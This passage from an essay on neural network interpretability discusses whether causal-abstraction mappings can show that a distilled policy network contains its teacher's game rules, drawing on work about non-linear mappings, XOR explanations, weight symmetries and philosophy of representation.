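The answer depends a lot on which mappings we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe another system that computes *B*₁ and also computes the final answer, *D*, directly from all four bits. It never compares the last two bits as a separate step. But they are equal exactly when *B*₁ and *D* agree, so an analyst can define *B*₂ as "1 if *B*₁ and *D* agree". Under this mapping, the system implements the original algorithm, but some interventions become contrived. To change *B*₁ while keeping this *B*₂ fixed, one has to also rewrite the formula for *D*.

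### Mappings that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of practically any network that solves it. They assume that:

- there are countably many possible inputs;
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input;
- every layer has some setting that produces each possible output;
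- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, a powerful enough mapping can itself recover the input from a layer's activations, run the algorithm, and write back whatever activations produce the required output.

They also trained mappings on language models with up to 410 million parameters. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply the name Juana. The candidate algorithm uses the order in which the names appear. With a powerful non-linear mapping, the algorithm correctly predicted the effect of every intervention, even in networks with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the predictions matched the networks' real ability much more closely. A non-linear mapping failed on names that weren't in its training data.

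Claims about a network's internals have some content if the mapping is limited, because they can then turn out to be false. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled reason to stop at linear mappings, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly.

Even strict limits may leave many explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0. The researchers matched the steps of two candidate algorithms to groups of neurons and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. They also found 85 parts of the network that compute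 XOR on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't reduce these to one. Larger networks generally had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates.

The explanation needn't be unique to answer the present question. If every surviving description of a counter-playing network includes the allowed moves, the network still contains that part of the old model, even if the descriptions differ in other ways. We can't tell from the XOR results how often this happens, because XOR has no rules separate from its answers. Training on several gates is promising, though, and a network that has to play for many goals might similarly have fewer rival descriptions.

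Researchers also don't always have so much freedom. With Leela, for instance, they didn't have to decide which activations belong to h4, and they could find the heads that follow a rook's moves without training a mapping.

### Different weights for the same function

This problem is different from the fact that many weight settings compute the same function, though the two are easy to confuse. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Three hidden units have six possible orders. With some types of unit, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves the outputs unchanged. Together, these changes give 48 equivalent settings for three units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

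These networks go through the same steps with their parts rearranged or their signs flipped, so if one of them contains the allowed moves of a game, they all do. The table player and the look-ahead player also make the same moves on 20 piles, but no reordering of parts would turn one into the other.

Glukhov uses such symmetries to argue that whether two trained networks count as the same model is a convention, and that anyone who makes such a claim should state which differences to ignore. That seems right about networks as wholes. But we can ignore the order of the units and still have a real disagreement about whether a network encodes the allowed moves.

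### What could make a description correct

Realists about causal structure hold that an analyst isn't free to decide what a network's parts stand for. This is a reply to an old objection that if the mapping can be chosen freely, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers answered that the object must have separate parts that affect one another in the same way as the parts of the computation. In the look-ahead player, one set of allowed moves controls the choice on every pile, no matter who examines the player, so realists think it is correct to say that the player contains the rule. But they have difficulty saying which parts of a trained network are natural enough to count, and the theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows how much depends on the answer.

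One can avoid this difficulty by saying that the better description is the one that predicts more. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as a reason to tolerate several explanations, as long as they help people predict and control the network. Geiger and colleagues think that questions about representation are best pursued together with questions about prediction and generalisation. On this view, a mapping that fails on new names is a bad one, whatever mathematics it uses. The view also explains why it is better to describe the table player as a list than as a player with the rules, since only the first description predicts that it will fail when the goal changes.

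The best description then depends on which questions we want to answer. Someone who only wants to predict ordinary chess games may do best to treat the network as a player with the full rules, while someone who plans to change the rules may not. Two descriptions can also be equally good at prediction. Méloux and colleagues mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who cares only about prediction has no reason to prefer either, whereas a realist might still think that one is true.

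A system's history could also decide the matter, contrary to the fifth premise. Philosophers including Fred Dretske, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have argued, in different ways, that what an internal state represents depends partly on how evolution or learning gave it its role. For example, if the remainder player trained only on the game with a limit of three counters, training produced its divisor of 4 because dividing by 4 gives good moves. But if it trained on many limits and learned to keep its divisor one above the current limit, there is a better case that the divisor represents the limit.

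*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) suggests that when scientists use a network as a model, building in constraints drawn from theory can help make the network represent its subject. MuZero's dynamics function might qualify as such a constraint, since its designers built it to replace the rules, but an ordinary policy network has no part built for that purpose.

However, two networks could have the same weights but different histories. One might come from distilled search, and the other from random numbers that happened to match. They would behave identically under every change to the goal or the rules. A network's history is therefore only indirect evidence of what it can do, though it may matter to what the network is about.

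On another view, the question applies only when the model and the procedure are separate parts. The remainder player plausibly lacks that division, so there may be no fact about whether the 4 belongs to its model or its procedure. But some systems without separate parts may still draw inferences.

*Literal Perceptual Inference* defends a notion of inference that doesn't need separate parts. It draws on the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who thought that when a person infers, all her earlier beliefs serve as premises. The conclusion is her whole revised view, which should be as coherent as possible without changing more than necessary. This can happen in parallel rather than step by step, and without her noticing. The paper argues that certain neural networks for perception literally infer in this sense. The case is less clear for a policy network, which may lack the model that the perceptual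 networks have of how their input arises. But if inference can be a single parallel adjustment, a network may be inferring from rules even if it doesn't store them separately.

Some researchers think the separation survives in ordinary neural networks. In *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, Sajid and Medrano (2025) used one unmodified language model to predict text from *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. They extended the text available to it either by adding one token at a time or by doubling the length at each step. They conclude that a network's architecture doesn't determine the computation people use it for.

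This is true, but the two schemes differed in what Sajid and Medrano gave the network. They didn't separate a world model from a procedure within a single pass, and a distilled policy does all its computation in a single pass. Even outside the network, the separation isn't clean. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats architecture and inference method as distinct, but adds that "the abstractions leak", because people design each with the other in mind.

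### What the teacher adds

The general argument is strongest when nobody knows the original split, as with a person's preferences. In distillation the split is known, because programmers wrote the teacher's rules and its search as separate pieces of code. Researchers can therefore ask whether anything in the student does the job of one particular piece of the teacher, without having to choose among all the algorithms that could describe the student.

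Whether to call the teacher's rules its model or part of its procedure is a matter of convention. Under either description, changing the line that lists the allowed moves would change the program's play in every position where it matters. Whether the student has a counterpart to that line is a question of fact, as long as researchers agree in advance on what kinds of mapping to allow.

The teacher also provides the answers for a test of the network. In the counter game, if an engineer adds 4 to the look-ahead player's allowed moves, its choice changes on 14 of the piles from 1 to 20. Suppose researchers distil the original player into a network and find a small edit that produces the new moves for piles up to 10. Eight of the changes are on larger piles, which weren't used to find the edit. If the edit also produces the right moves for those piles, it probably acts on something that the network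 uses as a rule. The researchers should also try the same procedure on a network with random weights, since Sutter and colleagues showed how easily a flexible method can succeed there.

Researchers usually test for causal abstraction by copying activations from one input to another. This can test for things that differ between positions, such as whether a pile is losing. But the allowed moves never differ in a network that has seen only one game, so no other run can supply the activations for "up to 4". Geiger and colleagues define causal abstraction broadly enough to include changes to how a part works as well as to its current value. To test for rules, researchers would probably need to edit the weights, as in Cruz's proposal to change how knights move.

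The distinction between rules and values isn't always clear even in the teacher, as AlphaZero's value estimates showed. Researchers could test a student for each separately. It might keep the teacher's judgement of which positions are good but have no usable record of how the pieces move.
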